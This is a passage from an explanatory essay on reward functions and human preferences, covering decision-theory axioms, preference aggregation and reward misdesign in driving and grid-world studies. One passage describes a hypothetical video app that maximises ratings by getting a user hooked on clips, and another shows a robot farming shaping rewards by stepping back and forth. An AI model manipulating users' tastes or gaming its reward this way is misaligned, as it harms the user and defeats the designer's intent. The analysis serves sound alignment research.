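One objection is that the woman has an exact preference but can't detect it. Chang replies that she is the authority on what tastes better to her, so there is little left for her to discover. That is a good reply for coffee and tea, but a weaker one for the choice between two countries, where some of the hesitation surely comes from not knowing what life in each would be like.

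Experiments suggest that people's preferences sometimes have gaps. Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti let people leave pairs of gambles unranked, and about 40% did so at least occasionally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude from this and similar work that utility functions at best approximate human preferences.

Defenders of completeness argue that gaps are irrational because they leave a person open to exploitation. Suppose the woman holds the fragrant tea. A trader offers to swap it for the coffee, and she may accept, since she doesn't rank them. The trader then offers to swap the coffee for the plain tea, and if she accepts that too, she ends up with a cup she likes less than the one she started with. Johan Gustafsson has used such a "money pump" to defend completeness, and then the other axioms about gambles. Elliott Thornley points out that she can escape by never accepting something she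 likes less than an option she has already turned down. She would then refuse the plain tea because she has already given up the fragrant one. Sami Petersen later turned this idea into a formal rule.

To avoid the problem this way, the woman must refuse the plain tea on a morning when she gave up the fragrant one, but she may accept it on a morning when she started with coffee. Her choice depends on what she gave up earlier, so a Markov reward can't guide it unless the state records that.

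A critic could also point out that, in this sequence of trades, she ends up with the coffee or the fragrant tea, just like someone who likes those two equally and likes the plain tea less. But unlike her, that person would pay a little to exchange plain tea for coffee.

When a person has not formed a preference between two options, an engineer might fill the gap with any convenient number, reasoning that neither option is worse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system built this way could steer people into the careers it rates highest before they have formed their own preferences.

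### Choices that go in a circle

The classic experiment on transitivity is Amos Tversky's, from 1969. He showed students pairs of these five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky displayed the chances as sectors of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He expected people to pick the bigger prize when comparing neighbours, so they would choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. But he expected them to choose e over a, because the difference in chances between those two is easy to see. Several students repeatedly chose in this circle over many sessions.

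The result is weaker than its fame suggests. Tversky first screened 18 students and kept the 8 who seemed most likely to show the effect. People also don't always answer the same question the same way, so some circles will appear by chance. When Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a more suitable test, only one of the eight students showed a significant violation. In a similar experiment by Michel Regenwetter and colleagues in 2011, nearly everyone's answers fitted a model in which a person's ranking varies from moment to moment but never goes in a circle.

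Transitivity therefore looks like a reasonable approximation for one person's choices. But because those choices vary, the designer still has to decide which of several rankings to write down.

### Certain gains and long shots

The evidence against independence is much stronger. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais designed pairs of choices that tend to lead people to break the axiom. Daniel Kahneman and Tversky used a version with smaller sums in 1979. A typical family's monthly income was then about 3,000 Israeli pounds.

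Kahneman and Tversky first offered a choice between 2,400 pounds for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Of 72 respondents, 82% took the certain 2,400. In a second choice, between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500, 83% took the chance of 2,500.

To see the conflict, give nothing a utility of 0 and 2,500 pounds a utility of 1, and let x be the utility of 2,400. Taking the certain sum in the first choice means that

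$$x > 0.33 + 0.66x,$$

so x must be more than 0.33/0.34, or about 0.971. Going for the 2,500 in the other choice means that 0.33 > 0.34x, so x must be less than 0.971. No number satisfies both, yet 61% of the respondents made both choices.

In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues asked 4,098 people in 19 countries the questions from the 1979 paper. The team replicated the results for 94% of the questions, though often with smaller effects.

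People seem to give extra weight to certainty, which could distort a reward function for driving. A designer might ask passengers what crash risk they would accept when staying parked is perfectly safe, then use their answers to set the crash penalty for a car stopped on the hard shoulder of a motorway, where waiting is also dangerous. If the passengers are like Kahneman and Tversky's respondents, the penalty will be too high for that situation.

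### Preferences that change

A preference can also depend on how somebody asks about it. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this in 1971 with pairs of bets such as these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

In one pair of bets, the safer bet has an average payoff of $3.95 and the riskier one $3.94. Many people chose the safer bet in pairs like this but put a higher price on the riskier one. Of 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. A reward function based on their choices would rank those bets in the opposite order from one based on their prices.

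A common explanation is that people construct a preference when they answer, rather than looking up a stored one, and that a question about prices draws their attention to the sums of money. If so, a designer who asks thousands of questions is partly creating the preferences she hopes to measure.

Preferences also change over months and years. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish several causes. Someone may learn more about the world or about what she enjoys, adapt to what is available, or set out to change her tastes, for example by practising an art until she can appreciate it. Methods that train on human comparisons don't track these changes by themselves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the resulting system as optimising against a static snapshot of preferences while the user and the world change.

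Collecting fresh ratings would fix the snapshot but create another problem when the agent itself can change the ratings. Suppose a video app's reward is the user's rating of what she watches. She rates documentaries 6 and short clips 2, but ten days of nothing except clips would get her hooked, and she would then rate clips 9. A documentary every day for 100 days earns the app 600. Clips every day earn it

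$$10 \times 2 + 90 \times 9 = 830.$$

By her original ratings, those 100 days of clips are worth only 200. An app that maximises the ratings she gives at the time will change her tastes, and she will then rate the app very highly.

Freezing the original ratings would stop this, but the app would then never account for her having learned to love opera. A designer could instead use the ratings she would give if she were better informed. That handles changes due to learning, but not cases in which an informed person simply comes to want something else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the designer then has to decide which changes are legitimate, and that there is no obvious way to do so. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that inferring preferences from behaviour mixes people's values with impulse, social pressure and addiction, with no way to separate them.

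In principle, the five axioms can accommodate changing tastes, because they apply to preferences over whole histories, and a history can include what the user watched and how her ratings changed. If she had a settled view about which futures are better, including those in which her tastes change, a reward might express it, but few people have such a view.

### Are the violations just mistakes?

Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that human behaviour departs from the axioms, but they distinguish expressing a goal from the behaviour that follows from pursuing it. Their theorem assumes only that people can express their goals rationally. A chess player who blunders away her queen still wants to win, so a reward function describing her goal would not reward the blunder.

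But Kahneman and Tversky's respondents were answering hypothetical questions about what they preferred, not pursuing anything. Such answers are about as close to expressing a goal as an experiment gets. The reply applies to them only if they would correct their answers when they noticed the conflict.

In 1974 Slovic and Tversky gave students written arguments for and against the independence axiom, and few changed their minds. More recently, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked participants which axioms they wanted their choices to follow, then showed them where their choices broke those axioms. Many participants kept the axioms and revised their choices. So the reply probably works for many, but not all, people who break independence. It should work even better for circular preferences, since hardly anyone who sees that her preferences are circular will insist on keeping them.

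Reflection can remove errors, but it doesn't fill gaps in a person's preferences. The woman with the coffee and the tea hasn't made an error, and pressing her for an answer would give her a new preference rather than uncover an old one. Reflection doesn't help with the video app either, because the user's tastes before and after the ten days of clips could each obey every axiom and still disagree with each other.

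Even where the reply works, a reward fits only the person's corrected preferences. Someone has to find the conflicts, show them to her and let her decide what to give up. This is feasible for two questions about money, but it would take hours for the 2,800 questions that Bowling and colleagues' algorithm might need for a very simple robot.

### Reasons and norms behind the preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even if people's preferences had the right structure, they would still be the wrong target. A preference is only a ranking of one option above another. People usually have reasons for the ranking, and they express them with concepts such as honest, helpful or cruel, which both describe an action and evaluate it.

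The reasons behind a preference matter when a system encounters a new situation. Suppose an editor prefers manuscript A to manuscript B. If she prefers A because it is novel, she will lose interest when she learns that somebody published the same result last year, but she won't if she prefers it because it is well written. Both reasons produce the same preference, so a reward fitted to that preference can't predict her reaction. More comparisons would help, but judging novelty requires knowledge of the whole field, which no list of the manuscript's features contains.

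Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that AI systems should follow the norms appropriate to their role, and that the people affected should negotiate these norms. A good assistant, for instance, recognises that some choices are hard and helps a person make an informed decision without choosing for her. It lets her values develop without manipulating them, and it may refuse to help her harm somebody else.

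They also argue that companies already do something like this without describing it that way. When annotators compare two chatbot answers, they usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful by a standard the company gave them, rather than which they would personally enjoy. The comparisons are therefore data about that standard, which is the real target.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Their method probably exaggerates somewhat how common this is, because they collected papers that cite at least one of four well-known works, most of which are about training on human comparisons.

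A defender of rewards can answer that a person can have preferences about norms. She can prefer histories in which the assistant tells the truth, and a utility function over whole histories can include that preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that utility functions are flexible enough for many such preferences, but they object that this flexibility makes the function almost impossible to identify. If somebody buys ten apples and then two oranges, she may like apples better, or she may assign a utility of 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else. Her purchases fit both explanations. This is a serious practical objection, but it doesn't show that no suitable reward exists.

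Another reply is that norms don't remove the need for trade-offs. An assistant that must be both honest and kind will sometimes have to trade a little of one for the other, and the people who negotiate its norms will disagree about how much. Someone still has to resolve those disagreements, and training a system by reinforcement learning still requires a score.

The two sides disagree less about narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a scalar reward is often fine for buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, because people there are willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. They reject using the same reward for a person's whole life. This is consistent with the successful systems, each of which was built for a single task.

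### Three people and three answers

A chatbot has millions of users, so its reward has to combine many people's preferences. Combining them can fail even if each person's preferences satisfy every axiom.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal compare three answers to a medical question. One is brief, one is cautious and one is detailed.

- Ann ranks them brief, cautious, detailed.
- Ben ranks them cautious, detailed, brief.
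- Cal ranks them detailed, brief, cautious.

Ann and Cal prefer the brief answer to the cautious one. Ann and Ben prefer the cautious answer to the detailed one. Ben and Cal prefer the detailed answer to the brief one. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, and together the majority preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the 1780s.

Such circles may be uncommon. If three people each ranked three answers at random, a circle would arise in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 5.6% of the time. Real people's rankings aren't random, and agreement makes circles rarer. But a chatbot can give far more than three answers to a question, so there are many more ways for a circle to occur.

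Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, work out what such a circle does to a reward model. The standard model assumes that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their rewards, Δr:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta r}}.$$

For a probability of 2/3, the difference must be ln 2, or about 0.69. The brief answer's reward must therefore exceed the cautious answer's by ln 2, the cautious answer's must exceed the detailed answer's by ln 2, and the detailed answer's must exceed the brief answer's by ln 2. Going once around the circle, the differences must add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. But for any three numbers,

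$$(r_1 - r_2) + (r_2 - r_3) + (r_3 - r_1) = 0.$$

No scalar reward can fit all three comparisons, however much data the designer collects. The best compromise gives all three answers the same reward, so the model predicts an even split for every pair, even though a clear majority prefers one answer in each pair.

A reward model first converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then scores the embedding, so two answers with the same embedding must get the same reward. Dong and colleagues split the model's avoidable error into an embedding loss, caused by treating different answers as the same, and an agreement cost, caused by pooled preferences that no scalar reward can fit.

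The medical answers show how error can move between embedding loss and agreement cost. Suppose the embedding doesn't distinguish the brief answer from the detailed one. On average, the merged answer beats the cautious one exactly half the time (2/3 for the brief answer and 1/3 for the detailed one), so the circle is hidden. All the error is then embedding loss, about 0.057 per comparison on the paper's scale. With an embedding that distinguishes all three answers, the embedding loss is zero, but the circle is visible and the agreement cost is 0.057, so the fit is no better.

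In experiments on synthetic data and on real ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues, richer embeddings lowered the embedding loss but raised the agreement cost. Their total was often lowest at a medium level of detail, and Dong and colleagues conclude that the richest representation can be a poor choice. But when embeddings are nested, meaning the richer one keeps every distinction the coarser one made, every reward available before is still available, so the best possible fit can't get worse. Where the measured total rose with nested embeddings, the likely cause is imperfect fitting, not circular preferences. It is more certain that circular preferences create a minimum error that no embedding can remove.

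### Adding up utilities

Majorities count heads and ignore how much each person cares. If strength of preference counts too, the circle can disappear. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal have these utilities:

| | Brief | Cautious | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Cal | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 19 | 11 |

The rankings are the same as before, but the totals put the cautious answer first, the brief one second and the detailed one last.

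In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that adding up is more than a convenient trick. His theorem assumes that each person's preferences obey the four axioms about gambles, that the combined preferences obey them too, and that the combined preferences follow the group whenever everyone agrees. The combined utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x).$$

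If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the lotteries must also rank equally in the combined preferences, so U can depend only on the individual utilities. A fair coin toss between two outcomes gives each person a utility halfway between their utilities for those outcomes, and U must also be halfway between its values for them. Apart from an arbitrary constant, the only functions that satisfy this condition for every such mixture are weighted sums.

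A weighted sum of scalar rewards is itself a scalar reward, so if every individual had a scalar reward, the group could have one too. People sometimes cite the theorem as a reason to align AI with everybody's combined preferences.

The theorem assumes that every person's preferences are complete, so it doesn't apply if even one person's preferences have a gap. It also requires that people agree on the probabilities. And it doesn't supply the weights, which can change which answer wins. Multiplying all of Cal's utilities by 3 leaves his own preferences unchanged, because the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary. But the totals become 25 for the brief answer, 19 for the cautious one and 31 for the detailed one, so the detailed answer, Cal's favourite, now wins. To choose the weights, somebody has to compare how much an answer matters to Cal with how much it matters to Ann, and their separate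 preferences don't determine that.

Harsanyi argued for giving everyone's utility equal weight by imagining a person who doesn't know which member of the group she will turn out to be. His argument still requires a common unit for measuring different people's utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that comparisons between people are sometimes possible, for example between one person's discomfort in wearing a mask and the severe illness the mask prevents in another. But they argue that such comparisons need a moral justification from outside utility theory.

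Some people also reject the requirement that the combined preferences obey independence. Peter Diamond made the best-known objection in 1967. If two patients need the same treatment and there is only one dose, tossing a coin to decide who gets it seems fairer than choosing one patient outright. But a weighted sum of the patients' utilities, with equal weights, rates the two procedures the same.

A sum of preferences also depends on which preferences are included. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The total may be a fair measure of the users' enjoyment, but it leaves out the copyright holders, and the same users would answer differently if asked whether the company ought to do it.

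### What pooled comparisons hide

Harsanyi's theorem describes how to combine utilities, but reward models learn from comparisons, which contain much less information. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, illustrate the difference with a company's chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. The company trains the chatbot on everyone's comparisons, and it learns to mention the grant less.

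Suppose 80% of users are well off and find the grant information a small nuisance, so leaving it out has a utility of 1 for them and including it has a utility of 0. For the other 20%, including it has a utility of 10 and leaving it out has a utility of 0. Including it has the higher average utility, at 0.2 × 10 = 2, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for leaving it out. But leaving it out wins 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model gives it the higher reward.

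Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard reward learning ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of winning a comparison against the other options. A slight preference counts as one win, the same as a strong one.

They prove that no algorithm can, in general, recover the average utilities from the same comparisons, even with unlimited data. In the college example, if the grant information were worth only 2 to the low-income students instead of 10, every user would answer every comparison exactly as before. But the average utility of including it would be 0.4, less than the 0.8 for leaving it out, so the correct ranking would be reversed.

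If the hidden differences between people act like random noise that affects every option in the same way, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility. The two rankings can differ when the effect of those differences depends on the option, as it does when some students need a grant and others don't.

The Borda count also gives annotators who understand it a reason to lie about their rankings. Suppose five annotators rank answers A, B and C, and an answer gets two points for each first place and one for each second place. Three annotators rank them A, B, C and the other two rank them B, A, C. A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who favour B pretend that A is the worst answer, A drops to 6 points and B wins with 7.

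Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model should output a range of possible scores for each answer, not just one. A wide range is then a sign that people disagree about the answer or judged it by different standards. They tested this on a public data set in which half the comparisons are about which answer is more helpful and half are about which is less harmful. A standard model trained on the mixture gave the harmful answer a higher score on 25.1% of prompts meant to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The figure was 13.4% for one of their models when they used a score near the bottom of each answer's range. With those scores, their model was slightly less accurate than the standard one at judging helpfulness, at 66.2% against 68.2%.

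The result depended on the caution. Without it, the same model preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time, more often than the standard model did. A cautious rule would need care in the college example, because people disagree about content like the grant information.

### Alternatives to one pooled reward

A designer who knows which group each annotator belongs to can train **a separate reward for each group**. In the college example, the chatbot could tell low-income students about the grant and not mention it to the others. This is the best solution when each user can be given a different answer. But it requires information that users may not want to share, and people within a group will still disagree.

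When everyone must get the same answer, the designer needs a rule for combining the group rewards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss giving more weight to the people whom a harm affects most, or letting the person with the strongest objection decide. Rules that protect the worst-off group are attractive, but they rank options by their lowest score, as the parent did when choosing a tutoring program, so in general no scalar reward expresses them.

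**Social-choice rules** explicitly treat comparisons as votes, so the designer can choose a voting rule instead of getting the Borda count by default. Dong and colleagues cite work by Hollender and Kraiczy, who adjust the weights in standard reward learning so that the result respects unanimous preferences and follows the majorities whenever these form a consistent ranking. The majorities among Ann, Ben and Cal don't form one, and Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule can fully solve this problem. With three or more options, every rule that turns people's rankings into a group ranking must sometimes ignore a unanimous preference, sometimes let the ranking of two options depend on a third, or give one person all the power.

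Some critics of pooling preferences don't think a better voting rule would fix the problem. *Position* (2026) agrees that standard training treats disagreement as noise, but it opposes aligning AI with aggregated preferences at all, arguing that even coherent and legitimate preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. That changes the target from what people want to what they ought to want, which somebody would have to decide.

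Designers can also **train on pairwise preferences without a separate reward model**, as in the popular method called direct preference optimisation. The trained chatbot still contains an implicit scalar reward, and Dong and colleagues show that circular preferences reduce its accuracy in the same way.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed, departs further from rewards. It learns the probability that people prefer one answer to another and doesn't require these probabilities to come from scores, so it can represent a circle. It then looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the three medical answers, that policy picks one at random with equal chances. Against this mixture, the brief answer ties with itself a third of the time, faces the cautious answer a third of the time and faces the detailed answer a third of the time,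 so its chance of winning is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The same is true of the other two answers, so nothing beats the mixture. But a patient who asks the question gets only one answer, and whichever it is, two of the three annotators would have preferred a different one.

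## Why designers write the wrong numbers, and how a reward can be checked

Even if a person's preferences obey the axioms, so that some scalar reward ranks every lottery as she does, someone still has to find that reward. Few designers would go through the thousands of questions in Bowling and colleagues' algorithm. Most write a formula, train an agent, watch what it does, then change the numbers.

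### Published rewards for driving

In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) examined the reward functions this process had produced for self-driving cars. They collected 19 papers, most from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and studied ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a run, so they wrote to the other nine teams for the missing details.

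Their simplest test compares two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Nobody would choose the crash. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to estimate both returns, and in seven of those nine, the reward function gave the crash the higher return.

The arithmetic for one of the seven shows how this can happen. The car earns the most, 4.9 points every tenth of a second, when it drives at 5 metres per second. It loses 10 points in a collision, but regains nearly all of them in a fifth of a second of driving at that speed. A parked car earns nothing and loses a little for wasting time.

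The other two rewards put the trips in the right order, but they still imply a strange attitude to risk. One, for crossing intersections where the view is blocked, gives 1 for getting across and −10 for a collision. If we leave out a small time penalty, driving and staying put have equal value when the car crashes once for every ten successful crossings. The other deducts at least 500 for a collision, but it also deducts a point for every second the car sits still.

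Knox and colleagues compared the nine rewards with American accident statistics. None required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even under the strictest one, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for such a teenager would still be worth sending out.

One of the seven rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The calculations also ignored discounting, which nearly all the papers used, but including it would usually make the rewards look worse, because the crash comes after the progress and so is discounted more. A fairer objection is that these were research projects, so the audit isn't evidence about the rewards that companies use on public roads.

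The low penalties may have been deliberate. If the penalty for collisions is large, an agent that drives badly at first may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives passably, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The second method requires the designer to know the true value.

Even progress towards the destination is hard to score. An obvious measure, the fraction of the route completed, gives the same score to a taxi that always drops its passenger halfway and a taxi that completes half its trips and cancels the others before they start. Knox and colleagues would much rather have the second.

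They also suggest measuring everything in money, because governments have already priced some of the harder items. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million. At that value, if a trip is worth $10 more than staying at home and death is the only risk, the trip is worth taking as long as the chance of death is below about one in 1.16 million. This gives the designer a defensible number for a fatal crash, but not for frightening a passenger or breaking a traffic law.

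### Rewards for apparent progress

A drive can last an hour, and a reward that arrives only at the end, known as a sparse reward, gives an untrained system very little to learn from. To speed up learning, designers often add rewards for signs of progress, which is called shaping. At least 13 of the 19 driving papers used shaping, for example by rewarding the car for staying near the middle of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes.

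Such rewards are hints about how to drive, and they can be wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. The designers of the racing agent noticed that their cars missed the best line around the track, partly because the reward kept them in the middle.

Goals that people really have can conflict as well. A reward for saving fuel, for instance, could discourage acceleration that would avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues reply that, with the right weights, trading one real goal against another leaves people better off overall. By contrast, an agent that gives up safety to stay in the middle of its lane gains something nobody wanted for its own sake.

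In Knox's grid, a hint about how to reach the goal can reward a robot more for never getting there. A designer might be tempted to replace the original reward of −1 per step with +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. A robot that starts four squares away then earns 4 by going straight to the goal, but it can earn more by stepping forwards and backwards indefinitely, which earns 1 every two steps.

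Ordinary discounting doesn't remove the problem. With a discount factor of 0.9, the straight route is worth

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 \approx 3.44,$$

while stepping forwards and backwards for ever is worth

$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} \approx 5.26.$$

### Hints that leave the ranking alone

The robot can exploit this reward because it gains a point for stepping forwards and loses nothing for stepping back. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general solution, potential shaping, which is the method that repaired an earlier version of the grid. Each move from s to s′ earns a hint of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ(s) is the potential of state s.

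To see why this is safe, add up the hints over three steps, discounting them like any other reward:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The potentials of the states in between each appear twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If G is the original return of a run of T steps, the return with hints is

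$$G' = G + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The middle term shrinks to zero if the run never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded. It is also zero if the run ends at the goal and the designer has set the goal's potential to 0. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it depends on where the robot starts, not on what it does. Every trajectory from that start gains the same amount, so the ranking of trajectories and lotteries stays the same.

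In the grid without discounting, the potential was minus the distance to the goal. A step towards the goal therefore earns a hint of +1 and a step away from it earns −1, so going back and forth earns nothing overall. The hints on any route from four squares away to the goal add up to 4. With the time penalty included, the straight route totals −4 + 4 = 0 and a ten-step route totals −10 + 4 = −6.

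The term for the last state can cause trouble if a time limit cuts runs short. Suppose two robots start four squares from the goal and run out of time after 20 steps, one of them one square from the goal and the other five squares away. The time penalty alone gives both −20. With the hints, they get −17 and −21, so the reward now ranks one failure above the other. The designer didn't ask for this ranking, though she may not mind it. Knox warns that people often overlook the assumptions behind this method.

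Knox and colleagues studied ten driving papers closely and found that eight used shaping. None of the eight kept the hints separate from the real reward or discussed whether the hints were safe. The researchers recommend writing the real reward first and adding any hints as a second function. The designer can then plot both returns during training to see whether the agent is getting better at the task or only at following the hints.

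### Trial and error

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of 24 experienced practitioners said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. The paper studies the consequences in Hungry Thirsty, a small simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. On each of 200 steps, the agent can move, eat or drink, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. It can't eat while thirsty, and it is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

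The designer chooses four numbers, one for each combination of whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty. The correct reward is 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise.

Booth and colleagues gave 30 people an hour each to choose the reward numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings. Most were doctoral students who had studied or used reinforcement learning. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 final rewards had a best policy that did the task as well as possible. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 still did, so the other 16 (53%) failed to express the task.

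The usual mistake was to score each situation by how good it seemed. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. With these rewards, the best policy is to stand by the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 on nearly every step. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only about a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of getting there without becoming thirsty. If it becomes thirsty on the way, it loses 1 on every step back to the water.

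During the session, 83% of participants made comments that showed them scoring situations this way, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. All but one used shaping, although the available algorithms could learn from the correct reward without it.

Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, meaning choosing a reward that suits one learning algorithm but not others. Using three standard algorithms, they retrained agents on all the rewards from the 22 participants who had tried several and whose final choice worked in at least the easier layouts. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a discarded reward did much better than the final one with at least one algorithm. One discarded reward led to about 138,000 steps without hunger over a million steps of training, while its replacement led to about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

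A larger experiment with no participants tested 5,196 sets of four numbers and ranked them by how well the trained agents did. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation was low partly because changing the discount factor changes the return itself. But the rankings for two different learning rates, which control how strongly each new experience changes the agent's estimates, also had a correlation of only 0.11. The learning rate doesn't affect which policy is best, so this low correlation must come from the learning process.

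The study was limited to one small world. Participants could win $10 if their agent did well over its whole training, so adding hints to speed up learning was a reasonable gamble. The overfitting test also used standard algorithms and settings instead of the ones participants had chosen. The 53% figure is more reliable because the researchers computed the best policy for each reward directly rather than relying on what an agent learned.

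### Rewards written by beginners

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested beginners rather than experts, and compared two ways of describing what a robot should do. A goal is a list of facts that should be true at the end. A reward gives points for taking an action while a fact is true, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding a suitcase.

Fifteen people watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they wrote a goal and a reward that would produce the same behaviour. Of the 45 rewards, 21 were correct (47%), compared with 8 of the 45 goals (18%). People often included facts that were true only partway through, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot later put it down.

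This advantage for rewards disappeared in two follow-up studies. When the videos identified which facts had stopped being true, five new participants got 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards right. In a version with only the suitcase task and points for facts alone, 15 people got two-thirds right with either method. The evidence therefore suggests that people are equally accurate with both methods. But in the main study, they spent an average of 149 seconds on a reward and 82 on a goal, and most found goals easier.

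Each of the beginners' tasks had only six or seven facts, four or five actions and no element of chance, and participants only had to reproduce one behaviour that they could watch on a screen. The experts in Hungry Thirsty had to write a reward that worked in 12 layouts with random thirst, so the matching 47% success rates are a coincidence. Four of the beginners' 21 correct rewards also let the robot score equally well by doing something else. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary and don't assume that they apply to more complex tasks.

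### When the designer misunderstands the task

A reward can match a designer's wishes exactly and still fail because she is wrong about how the world works. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a robot that can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the robot can do nothing more after reaching either. The supervisor wants the safe state but is wrong about which switch leads to it.

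Suppose a designer is mistaken about which switch a robot should press. If her reward gives points for pressing switches, she will reward the wrong one, and a reward that makes the robot press the right one will look like a mistake to her. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that no reward can satisfy her expectations both in the world as she imagines it and in the world as it is.

She could avoid this mix-up by rewarding arrival in the safe state, whichever switch leads there. This is a good reason to score outcomes rather than actions. But scoring outcomes only helps with the ones she has thought of. A designer who doesn't know that her robot can jump onto the table won't penalize it for doing so.

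One method, inverse reward design, treats a written reward as a clue to what the designer wanted. It assumes that the reward worked in the situations she had in mind and infers what she probably wanted elsewhere. Booth and colleagues think their results support this approach, since many participants' rewards worked in the easy layouts but not in the hard ones. Mechergui and Sreedharan object that inverse reward design still looks for a single reward that fits both the world the designer imagined and the real one. They would instead use the reward to work out which states she expects the robot to reach or avoid, and then ask her about them.

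### Checks that need only arithmetic

A designer can catch many of these errors before training by extending the comparison between crashing and staying parked to other tasks. She picks two trajectories, where everyone concerned would agree on which is better, and checks whether that one has the higher return. If a trained agent has already done something odd, she can compare its trajectory with a copy that leaves out the odd part. If the odd version has the higher return, the reward is probably the cause.

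Designers can use indifference points to test the size of the numbers. In the earlier example, with 10 for arriving and −50 for crashing, driving was worth the same as staying parked when the crash risk was one in six, or five successful trips for each crash. Knox and colleagues count a crash as half a trip, since it happens halfway, which makes 5.5 trips. If each trip is 10 kilometres, this reward implies that one crash every 55 kilometres is acceptable. To require the 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash that American drivers average, the designer would have to set the crash reward at about −829,000.

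Most people can't judge whether −50 is a reasonable number, but they can see at once that a crash every 55 kilometres is far too many. Converting the number to a crash rate makes the error obvious, though the designer still has to decide what rate is acceptable.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of Muslimani and colleagues combines many comparisons into one score. A person ranks a set of trajectories or lotteries, and the designer ranks the same set by return or expected return. P is the number of pairs that both put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ counts the pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ counts those tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is

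$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}.$$

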